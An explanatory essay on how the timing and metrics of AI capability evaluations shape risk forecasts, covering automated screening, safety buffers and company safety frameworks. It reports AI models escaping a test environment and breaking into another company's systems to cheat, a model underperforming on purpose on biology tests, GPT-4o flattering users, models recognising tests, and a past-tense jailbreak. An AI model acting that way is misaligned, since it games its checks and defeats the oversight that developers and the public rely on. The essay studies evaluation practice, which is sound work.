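# How the timing and metrics of AI evaluations shape forecasts of advanced AI risk

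## What evaluations measure and how a risk forecast is built from them

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or what effects its use might have. Developers run evaluations for commercial reasons, such as comparing a new model with the last one, and to find out whether a model could help cause serious harm. The harms that get most of the attention are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and damage from models that act on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies have published safety policies that tie their safeguards, and sometimes the decision to release a model, to evaluation results.

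Companies rely on tests because developers do not program a model's abilities directly. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model does well on its training material, and the model develops abilities in the process, some of them unplanned. In *Declare and Justify*, a critical analysis of the assumptions behind safety testing, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. They quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game". Yet a safety policy needs such predictions, because safeguards take time to build and work on them should start before a dangerous model exists. In practice, developers test the models they have and use the results to predict what later models will be able to do.

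### Automated and in-depth evaluations

An automated evaluation is a test that a computer runs and scores without human judgement. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose answers a program can check. SWE-bench, for example, uses real problems that programmers reported in public software projects, and a model passes a task when its changes to the code fix the problem. Building such a test may take a lot of work, but running it on the next version of a model takes little more than computer time, so developers can repeat it as often as they like.

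In-depth evaluations are slow and expensive because they need people. Some are expert red-teaming, in which specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Others are uplift studies, which are experiments that compare what people achieve with and without the model. OpenAI's safety policy distinguishes between two kinds of test in much the same way.

Some evaluations take much longer than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes current practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. It reports that comparing a new model with older ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, takes days. Checking whether a model removes a particular obstacle to an attack, such as a lack of laboratory skill, can take a couple of weeks once the model is near a worrying level. The most realistic exercises simulate a long attack from start to finish,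 and they take so much time and money that the Forum doubts developers can run them on every model.

The more expensive, in-depth tests resemble a real attack more closely. A common automated test of hacking skill is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. This covers only a small part of what a real attack involves. A red team can follow up a half-successful answer, and an uplift study measures what people actually manage to do. In-depth tests also have faults. A small trial can miss a real effect by chance, and organisers who give participants a laboratory, materials and a clearly stated goal remove obstacles that an attacker would face.

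Automated tests also cover some risks that experiments with human participants can easily miss. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyber harm, describes a technically skilled attacker who builds an autonomous agent around the model. The agent may achieve more than the attacker could by questioning the model directly. A test in which the model works alone covers that route.

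Evaluators also need to separate a model's *capabilities*, which are what it can do under given conditions, from its *propensities*, which are what it tends to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a July 2026 episode in which OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got out of their closed environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat. The models needed capability to exploit an unknown software flaw, but their use of it against an outside company to get the answers reflected propensity. A high score for hacking skill would have given little reason to expect that attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that proof a system can complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will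 succeed.

*Elicitation* is evaluators' use of prompting, tools and further training to get a model to show its full ability. A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen scores zero because of its safety training, but it may still have the knowledge, and an attacker who gets round that training may be able to extract it. Some developers therefore keep versions that refuse less often, solely for testing.

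A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires new safeguards or a halt. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a biological weapon. A test produces a score, so someone has to decide which score counts as "significant help".

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, says the leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law. A much better model could score only a few points higher.

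### When a model can be tested

Before training starts there is no model to test, so developers make predictions based on the planned amount of computation, changes in design and the record of earlier models. Some developers test a model for dangerous capabilities only if it uses at least a set amount of computation or specialises in a worrying area, such as biological sequence data.

During training, developers can run tests that need few resources on saved copies of the unfinished model. One early measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity on scientific papers suggests a better grasp of their content. The Frontier Model Forum treats such measures as leading indicators. A sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models can prompt closer examination, although nobody can yet reliably predict what real-world ability a given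 benchmark gain will bring. An unfinished model may also fail a test that it would pass after fine-tuning, the later training that adapts it to particular tasks.

Developers often deploy a model internally, for use within the company, before releasing it to the public. Testing before internal deployment does little to reduce the risk from amateur criminals, who do not yet have access to the model. It matters if the model could take unplanned actions of its own or undermine the tests, or if a capable state might steal it.

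The fullest testing usually comes before public release, when the model is nearly finished. Testing continues after release, alongside monitoring, partly because users keep finding better prompts and tools, so an ability that nobody could elicit at launch may emerge months later. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) gives an example from medicine. An American database of device failures revealed faults linked to patients' race, and health officials used it to write new guidance on whom manufacturers should include in trials before sale.

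The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI follows a similar schedule. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the schedule consists of lighter tests at early trigger points, a full risk assessment before the model reaches the market, and monitoring afterwards. Under such a schedule, earlier judgements rely more on automated tests.

### From a score to a decision

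A score describes performance on one test. The decision it feeds into concerns harm that has not happened, possibly from a model that does not exist. Four inferences connect the two:

1. from the score to what the present model can do;
2. from the present model's ability to a later model's ability;
3. from ability to harm in the world;
4. from expected harm to a decision about safeguards, training or release.

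A test score shows a model's present ability only if the test measures what it claims to measure, the model did not see the answers in training, and the evaluators elicited its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart add that a low score is reassuring only if the test task is *necessary* for the dangerous one, so that a model that fails the test cannot do the dangerous task. If there is another route to the same harm, failing the test is weak evidence of safety. How thoroughly evaluators must elicit the ability also depends on the threat. For misuse, they need to do at least as well as a plausible attacker would. For a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker to match, so they need to get close to the model's true limit, which the model might hide by underperforming on purpose.

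Official guidance has concentrated on this inference, but even that guidance is at an early stage. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the US standards agency NIST took comments until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

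To forecast what later models will be able to do from what current models can do, developers look for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. A precursor gives useful warning only if it does appear first, the gap before the dangerous ability is long enough, and developers test often enough to run a test during that gap. Forecasters must also track what changes between models, including data, training methods and computing power.

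Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that nobody could rigorously justify the assumption that precursor abilities appear before dangerous ones, or any estimate of the gap between them. The two may arrive together because both depend on a third factor, and there may be too few generations of models before the dangerous ones for forecasters to build a track record. Barnett and Thiergart did not count how often precursors have failed in practice, and their argument shows only that the inference is unproven, not that it is wrong.

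**Ability to harm** depends on who has the model. In CSIS's account, a particular harm becomes feasible for an actor once they have enough money, skill, materials and access. AI brings actors closer to that point, but the same help may be enough for a well-equipped laboratory and leave a novice far short. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work.

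A forecaster can estimate risk from such results by combining the measured uplift with the number of people who could attempt an attack and the likelihood that they try. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 people could try, one in a hundred does, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1. If a model raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected number rises to 0.3. An uplift study helps estimate the change from 1% to 3%. Estimates of the other factors come from intelligence work, history or expert opinion, and a tenfold error in any of them produces a tenfold error in the forecast.

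To get from an estimate of harm to a decision, someone must have settled beforehand how much risk is too much, and the people with authority must get the result in time and act on it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European code lets developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but requires them to define it in advance, which stops them from relaxing it when a launch is near. Many judgements are still open. For example, the Frontier Model Forum lists as future work the question of when a capability becomes concerning enough to call for more safeguards.

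### Three errors and the evaluation gap

A forecast that comes out of this chain can understate a risk, overstate it, or get it right too late.

Evaluations understate risk when elicitation is weak or when a search for faults misses the worst ones. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities for AI safety, points out that the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. It cites OpenAI's tests of April 2025, which reportedly missed how readily a version of GPT-4o flattered its users and affirmed unhealthy behaviour. A forecast can overstate risk if the model has memorised benchmark answers, or if the forecaster overlooks the difference between writing a protocol and carrying it out in a laboratory.

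Even when every test is accurate, the warning can come too late to be useful. Suppose a model crosses a threshold in March, staff begin using it in April, and the in-depth evaluation reports the crossing in June. The detection lag, meaning the time between the crossing and its detection, is three months, and for two of them the company has used the model without the safeguards its policy requires. A quick weekly test would shorten the lag even if each run were less accurate, so a developer can end up accepting less accurate results to get them sooner. Errors can also cancel out. A forecaster who underestimates a model's knowledge and ignores the difficulty of laboratory work may arrive at a nearly correct forecast by luck, then make a worse one after correcting only one of the two mistakes.

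Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. The report gives three reasons. First, many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to, for instance because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Second, benchmark results leave out much of how a model behaves with real users. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Third, no set of tests can anticipate every failure. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has bypassed some models' safety training. The report adds that models distinguish tests from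 real use more often than they did a year earlier, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Evaluations can overstate how useful a model is and also miss harmful abilities in the same model. Bengio and his co-authors find that controlled tests often make models look more useful than they are. For example, an agent wrote working code that still needed a good deal of human repair before anyone could use it in a real project. They also worry that harmful abilities will go unnoticed.

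It is an open question whether relying on frequent automated tests of current models biases developers' judgements about risks that appear only at higher levels of capability, and if so, in which direction. One view is that these tests give enough warning if developers run them often and act well before models reach a dangerous level. Some critics argue that the tests make later risks look too small, because they miss abilities that nobody has elicited and dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Others argue that they make risks look too large or too near, because success on well-defined, checkable tasks carries over poorly to real-world conditions.

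## The case for frequent automated tests with a safety buffer

People who favour frequent automated tests point to how often developers now change their models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced a new version of the company's safety policy, explains that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". A team of specialists cannot run a weeks-long test on every version at that pace, so many versions would probably go untested without faster tests.

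Regular testing also makes sudden jumps in scores easier to see. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers give partial credit on hard tasks or test the component skills separately, so scores can start to rise before any model completes the whole task. The Forum adds that developers who increase their models' abilities in small, planned steps typically face fewer surprises.

Supporters of frequent automated tests accept that these tests measure danger imperfectly, but want to use them to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. They also leave a safety buffer to account for dangers the tests miss and capabilities that developers and users add before the next test.

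### Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) turns this argument into a procedure. It tracks three kinds of ability: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches "High", and while it is still developing a model that reaches "Critical".

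Before releasing any model that the policy covers, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of abilities that serve as proxies for a dangerous one. In biology, for instance, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information about five stages of making and using a weapon, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Each scalable evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Choosing the score in advance makes it harder for staff who want to launch a model to dismiss a high score afterwards.

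OpenAI's in-depth evaluations, which it calls "deep dives", provide more evidence about a particular model and let OpenAI check whether its automated tests measure the right things. If a model reaches the indicative threshold in biology but red-teamers find that it cannot help a novice, OpenAI learns that the test may overstate what models can do and can take this into account when it tests the next model.

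The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that advises the company's top management. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive. If the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, it can also conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further, without any in-depth evaluation of that model. The group found o3 and o4-mini, the first models OpenAI released under version 2, below High in all three areas.

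The policy requires a full review of every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and of major advances in agents that only staff use. It requires one for small updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Someone has to notice such an increase before that last rule applies, and a quick test of each update is the obvious way to do it. OpenAI has since moved to extend the framework with a broader approach, announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

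### What triggers a test

Other developers specify the timing of tests more exactly in their policies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found provisions on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of them.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the most explicit rule. Staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model qualified if its results on automated tests corresponded to at least a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in how developers use it. It also qualified if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had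 no better way to measure them. If neither condition held, the policy required no further testing.

A compute trigger covers improvements from bigger training runs, and a calendar trigger covers those from better elicitation after training. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 around periodic risk reports. Google DeepMind's early policy also planned for a safety buffer, while its version 3.0 ties risk assessments to releases and to material changes in a model.

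| Policy | What triggers a test or assessment | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation | A comprehensive assessment |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance | A further risk assessment |
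| Microsoft | Set points during and after the main training run and before release, and at least every six months | A deeper assessment of any model with frontier capabilities |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | An evaluation for loss-of-control risks |
| Magic | More than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark | A full system of dangerous-capability tests before substantial further development |
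| EU code of practice | Points that the developer defines by time, computation, stage of development, user access or similar measures | A broader or deeper assessment if the results call for it |

The European code requires developers to fully assess a model before it reaches the market and to update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. In between, they may rely on "lighter-touch" evaluations at the code's trigger points. These evaluations are exempt from the standards in the code's appendix on rigorous testing, which include state-of-the-art elicitation and precautions against a model that underperforms on purpose. They can therefore use weaker elicitation, which makes them more likely to miss an ability.

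### Screening fifty versions

Doctors often screen many people with a cheap test and send those who test positive for a better one. The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Suppose a developer produces 50 versions of a model, 2 of which are over a capability threshold. An automated test catches 90% of the versions over the threshold and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, while an in-depth evaluation makes no mistakes.

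On average, the automated test flags 1.8 of the 2 dangerous versions and 9.6 of the 48 others. The developer therefore studies about 11 versions in depth instead of 50, and misses an average of 0.2 dangerous versions. Two weeks per study is towards the upper end of the Frontier Model Forum's estimate for testing whether a model removes an obstacle to an attack. At that rate, one team would need about 23 weeks to study the flagged versions and 100 weeks to study all 50.

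The screen also catches more dangerous versions than slow tests alone. A developer who could run only 11 in-depth studies and chose the versions at random would catch fewer than 0.5 dangerous versions on average, compared with 1.8 with the screen. In practice, a developer would not choose at random. Abilities also usually carry over from one version to the next, so a later study might reveal what an earlier one had missed, but by then people might have used the dangerous version for months.

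Only about one in six flagged versions in this example is over the threshold, so most of the alarms are false. Supporters can accept this because a false alarm leads to an extra study, while a miss might lead to a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may choose to include too many models for this reason. If the developer lowers the score that triggers a study, the test might catch 98% of dangerous versions and wrongly flag 40% of the others. The number of studies would then rise to about 21, and the average number of misses would fall to 0.04.

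OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian law. The framework describes tests that suit this role. They can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it.

If each dangerous version has an independent 10% chance of going undetected, the developer will miss two in a row only 1% of the time and five in a row only once in 100,000 times. The main reason to test often is that a later test can catch what an earlier one missed. These probabilities look much less reassuring if the misses share a cause.

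Now suppose that the test fails because the evaluators never gave the model a tool that attackers use. The test will miss every version that needs the tool to become dangerous. If there is a 10% chance of such a blind spot and the test otherwise works perfectly, the average number of misses among the two versions is still 0.2, but the chance of missing both is now 10%. With five dangerous versions, the chance of missing all of them is also 10%, and running the same test more often does not reduce it.

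The 90% figure is an estimate from models that developers have already studied. A new kind of model, with abilities the test was not built to detect, could sharply lower it without warning in the scores. OpenAI aims for tests with high *recall*, the share of dangerous models that they catch, and high *precision*, the share of flagged models that are dangerous. Developers can't know either without in-depth evaluations, including evaluations of models that the automated test has cleared.

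The choice of models for deep dives therefore matters. A developer that studies only flagged versions will learn about false alarms but almost nothing about misses. Checking a small random sample of the cleared versions helps only a little. In the example with a blind spot, about 40 versions pass the screen, including both dangerous ones, and a random sample of 4 would include a dangerous one only about a fifth of the time. A developer would do better to check the most capable cleared versions, or those with new tools. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework provides for "periodic" deep dives to validate the automated tests, which is the right remedy in principle, but it leaves much of their timing to the advisory group.

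### What the safety buffer has to cover

A good test result shows that a model can do at least what it did in the test. But a developer deciding whether the model is safe needs to know the most it could do, including with tools and prompts nobody has tried yet. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result of any single attempt to elicit the model's abilities as a lower bound.

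*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, argues for a safety buffer because test results are a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Developers can turn the lower bound into an upper bound by adding a conservative estimate of the additional capability that better elicitation or tests would reveal. If even the upper bound is below the dangerous level, they have a reason to go ahead.

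Suppose a score of 80 on some test marks the dangerous level. Past models have gained at most 10 points between full tests. Better prompts and tools have added up to 6 points after release, and the score may be 4 points too low. These allowances add up to a buffer of 20 points, so the developer acts at 60. A model that scores 59 today should be no higher than 79 when the next test is due.

More frequent tests allow a smaller buffer. If the developer tests twice as often and ability grows steadily, the allowance for growth falls from 10 points to 5, and the developer can wait until a model scores 65. Anthropic's fourfold trigger implied a similar calculation, in which the buffer had to exceed what a model could gain from a fourfold rise in effective compute plus six months of better elicitation.

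The buffer works only if those allowances are large enough. If the next model gains 15 points instead of 10, the model that scored 59 could reach 84 before anyone tests again. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that extrapolation becomes less reliable as models approach a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark could mean real progress towards a dangerous ability. Developers most need the buffer near that threshold. They must also assume that test scores will rise before the dangerous ability appears, but precursor capabilities can fail to give that warning.

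A buffer deliberately treats a model as more dangerous than its score suggests. Supporters can therefore agree that automated tests make models look weaker than they are and still rely on those tests, as long as the buffer is about as large as the error. If the buffer is too large, the developer will delay useful models and use scarce expert time on harmless ones.

As a further safeguard, some developers release a model in a form that they can quickly change or withdraw. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that, with such models, people would probably notice small-scale misuse before it grew. The Forum accepts the approach for risks that grow gradually, but warns that it offers little help against sudden, severe harm.

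### The complaint about o1

To avoid releasing a dangerous model, a developer can either test the final model thoroughly and delay the launch until the results are in, or test an earlier, similar model and require a score far enough below the dangerous level to cover later improvements. Critics complained that OpenAI did neither with o1, a reasoning model released in full in December 2024. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, which did worse on some tests than the already released o1-preview. They presumed it had done so to avoid rushing the tests. Without a buffer, however, the checkpoint's results could not show that the stronger final model was safe.

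*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the same gap in version 2, which still calls for testing before release and does not mention a safety buffer. The commentary argues that delaying a release is costly and usually unnecessary, and that a company unwilling to delay would do better to use a buffer than to rush all its tests before launch. This criticism of OpenAI also supports the general approach of testing early and leaving room for error.

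Testing a checkpoint is defensible if the evaluators can tell how much the model changes afterwards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are trying to do this by studying a late checkpoint in depth and then using automated measures to confirm that the final model stays within set bounds. The Forum says the technique is not yet reliable, so developers make conservative assumptions about the changes.

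OpenAI's policies address part of the complaint. Under version 2, the company starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before any formal finding. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also calls for "appropriate safety margins", without specifying their size. OpenAI reports there that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

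OpenAI did something similar with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it judged that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools and kept many research tasks on hold until they met stricter security rules. After further evaluations, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model met the threshold. OpenAI thus tightened its safeguards more than three weeks before it was confident of the result, as supporters of early testing would recommend. The episode is weaker evidence about how often such tests miss a dangerous model, because OpenAI caught this one.

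## The case that automated tests make later risks look too small

A safety buffer works only if developers can estimate how far a test score falls short of what a model can do. Critics of heavy reliance on automated tests doubt that anyone can make that estimate, and they expect most errors to make the risk look too small. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept that tests can prove a model has certain abilities and, with enough effort, help assess the misuse of existing models. But they deny that tests can show what a model is unable to do or reliably forecast what later models will do.

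### Why a failed test proves little

A test score is only a lower bound on ability, since a model that fails a task may have lacked a tool, misread the instructions or underperformed on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators cannot find the upper bound because they have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited all of a model's abilities. A model might have only some of the skills a dangerous task needs and pick up the rest from material in its prompt.

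The main example dates from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, solved 5% of the tasks in one part of a security benchmark. When other researchers changed the software around it, the same model solved 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

This is an extreme case, and Barnett and Thiergart note that scores on other benchmarks rose more steadily as people improved the set-up around an unchanged model. OpenAI now tests with the best supporting software it has, which should prevent errors as large as this one. But the set-up probably still affects scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, includes results from Irregular, an outside security company. In simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86% of the time and the older GPT-5.2 Thinking 100%. Irregular ran the two models with different supporting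 software, which may explain the older model's higher score.

Developers can correct for causes of underestimation that they know about. For example, GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to fully answer 30% of the questions in one of OpenAI's biology tests. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts these refusals as correct answers. A model that answers half the questions correctly and refuses 30% would score 80%, which probably overstates its knowledge.

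Other causes are harder to correct. Evaluators can train a model to show a skill if they have examples of it, such as known security flaws, but they have no examples of an attack that no human has thought of. A model may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on biology and chemistry questions, even when its instructions gave it no goal that would explain it.

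### When precursors give no warning

A precursor capability gives warning only if evaluators can measure it and detect it before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart describe one case where a precursor gives warning and two where it doesn't. The table illustrates all three with invented numbers, where 1 is the effective compute of today's model.

| Case | Precursor appears at | Dangerous ability appears at | Testing at every fourfold rise (4, 16) | Testing at every doubling (2, 4, 8, 16) |
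|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 3 | 12 | Warning at 4 | Warning at 4 |
| Tests too infrequent for the gap | 5 | 12 | No warning | Warning at 8 |
| No earlier precursor | 12 | 12 | No warning | No warning |

If developers test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, they can be sure of a warning only if the dangerous ability needs at least four times as much effective compute as the precursor. Even then, they may have too little time to build safeguards. More frequent tests help when the gap is narrow, though not when the two abilities arrive together, so this part of the argument is a reason to run more automated tests.

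A missed warning matters less for misuse by outsiders than for misalignment, because a developer can still test the finished model before releasing it. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might do damage before that test, during training or while staff are using it.

OpenAI's record in cybersecurity is some evidence that tests of weaker models can give warning. In the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI placed the model below its High threshold for cybersecurity but expected models to cross it "in the near future". About three months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

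The scores did not rise steadily in between. On the 15 simulated attacks that OpenAI used in February 2026, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9, its successor GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. Someone who compared only the first two results would have seen no progress. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the next threshold, Critical, less than seven months after the first High rating.

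### How the supply of tests selects the risks

Even a perfect test gives no warning about a danger it does not cover. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to overlook some dangers because models learn from different material than people do. A language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that no human expert had considered.

Company policies can widen this gap by favouring dangers that are easy to test. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Measurable" means that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for the harm. OpenAI can therefore leave a plausible and severe danger without full tracking because nobody has a good test for it.

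The criterion has a sensible purpose. A threshold that nobody can measure gives staff no clear point at which to act, and a vague test makes it easy for a company to find the answer it wants. OpenAI also has a place for risks that do not yet qualify, which it calls Research Categories. In 2025 these were:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
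- sandbagging, or performing differently in tests than in real conditions;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving and resisting shutdown;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI says nobody can fully study without classified information.

OpenAI promises to study these risks, develop tests and review the findings periodically, but not to test for them before each release. The risks have no High or Critical thresholds of their own, though some can still affect decisions. For example, if a model reaches the High threshold in a tracked area and also shows long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment.

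OpenAI's framework listed safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for using a High cybersecurity model widely inside the company. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it, but acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and had relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

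The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy and therefore California's AI safety law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI denied any violation and told Nolan that its internal experts had confirmed the proxy results.

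OpenAI handled two uncertain abilities of the same model differently. In cybersecurity, the model passed all three tests that had thresholds. OpenAI did not know whether the model was truly High, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. For long-range autonomy, it had no settled threshold, and it did not apply the extra safeguards because it had found no evidence of the ability. It was monitoring staff use of the model, but said this would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report. This difference is the best evidence in the case for the selection argument, because a missing test left the company without a trigger for caution.

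The episode does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to act against its developer's wishes. But five months later, other OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to, and OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

Research Categories also do not cover everything that OpenAI stops tracking. The 2025 framework removed persuasion from the tracked risks without making it a Research Category, a decision that the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* strongly criticises. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria, including its definition of severe harm, and that much of the problem needed solutions across society, so measurability was not the main reason it gave. A law can still require a company to assess a danger before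 the company has a test it trusts. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### What a single pass mark hides

Another criticism is that pass-or-fail tests provide little information unless models are close to the pass mark. A test that measured progress across several orders of magnitude would be more useful, because forecasters could follow the trend long before a model became dangerous.

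Suppose four successive models succeed at a difficult attack once in 10,000 attempts, once in 1,000, once in 100 and once in 10. A model passes one of OpenAI's simulated attacks if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so these models would have about a 0.2%, 1.6%, 15% and 81% chance of passing. The first three would most likely all fail, and a forecaster who saw only those results would see no progress until the fourth. A forecaster who measured the success rate itself could see the tenfold improvements from the start.

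Detecting a success rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of attempts, which is only possible at reasonable cost with automated tests. The criticism therefore applies to how developers design and report these tests, and is not a reason to run fewer of them.

A pass mark can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On the benchmark OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the difference is about 3 attempts out of 102. In the simulated attacks, GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, which is much better evidence of a change.

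Some developers are moving towards finer scales. In an announcement updated in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to the critical levels it already used. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published in November, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants to base these limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

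Perplexity changes gradually, so it can show progress while a model is still well below a danger level. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A forecast based on perplexity alone could therefore understate a model's abilities, even though perplexity has no pass mark.

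### Whether the errors run one way

Weak elicitation lowers scores, because a model looks weaker than it is when evaluators fail to find a better prompt or tool. If the error is constant, it makes the danger look too distant. Suppose three successive models score 40, 50 and 60 on an open-ended scale, but their true abilities are 50, 60 and 70, and 80 is dangerous. The scores suggest that the dangerous model is two generations away, when it is the next one.

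The error may not stay constant. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, very tentatively, that future models may be easier to elicit because they will depend less on special software. If so, scores would rise faster than true abilities, and extending the trend could produce a forecast that is too high even if every past score was too low. Suppose three successive models have true abilities of 60, 70 and 80 but score 40, 55 and 70. Extending the scores gives 85, 100 and 115 for the next three models, while their true abilities will be 90, 100 and 110. The forecast is too low for the first of these models and too high for the third.

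A lower bound on a model's test performance is also not a lower bound on the harm it could do. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a model that scores 60% on a set of security questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from that set. They stress that a model may do better outside the test. It may also do worse. OpenAI's simulated networks, for example, lack the active defences of a well-protected target and have fewer distractions than a real network.

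The argument about precursors mostly shows uncertainty, because the gap before a dangerous ability may be narrower or wider than developers expect. If it is wider, they will raise the alarm too soon. The selection argument is better evidence of a bias towards underestimation, because a danger without a test adds nothing to the measured risk. But developers will underestimate the total risk only if they treat untested dangers as absent and do not ask experts to judge them.

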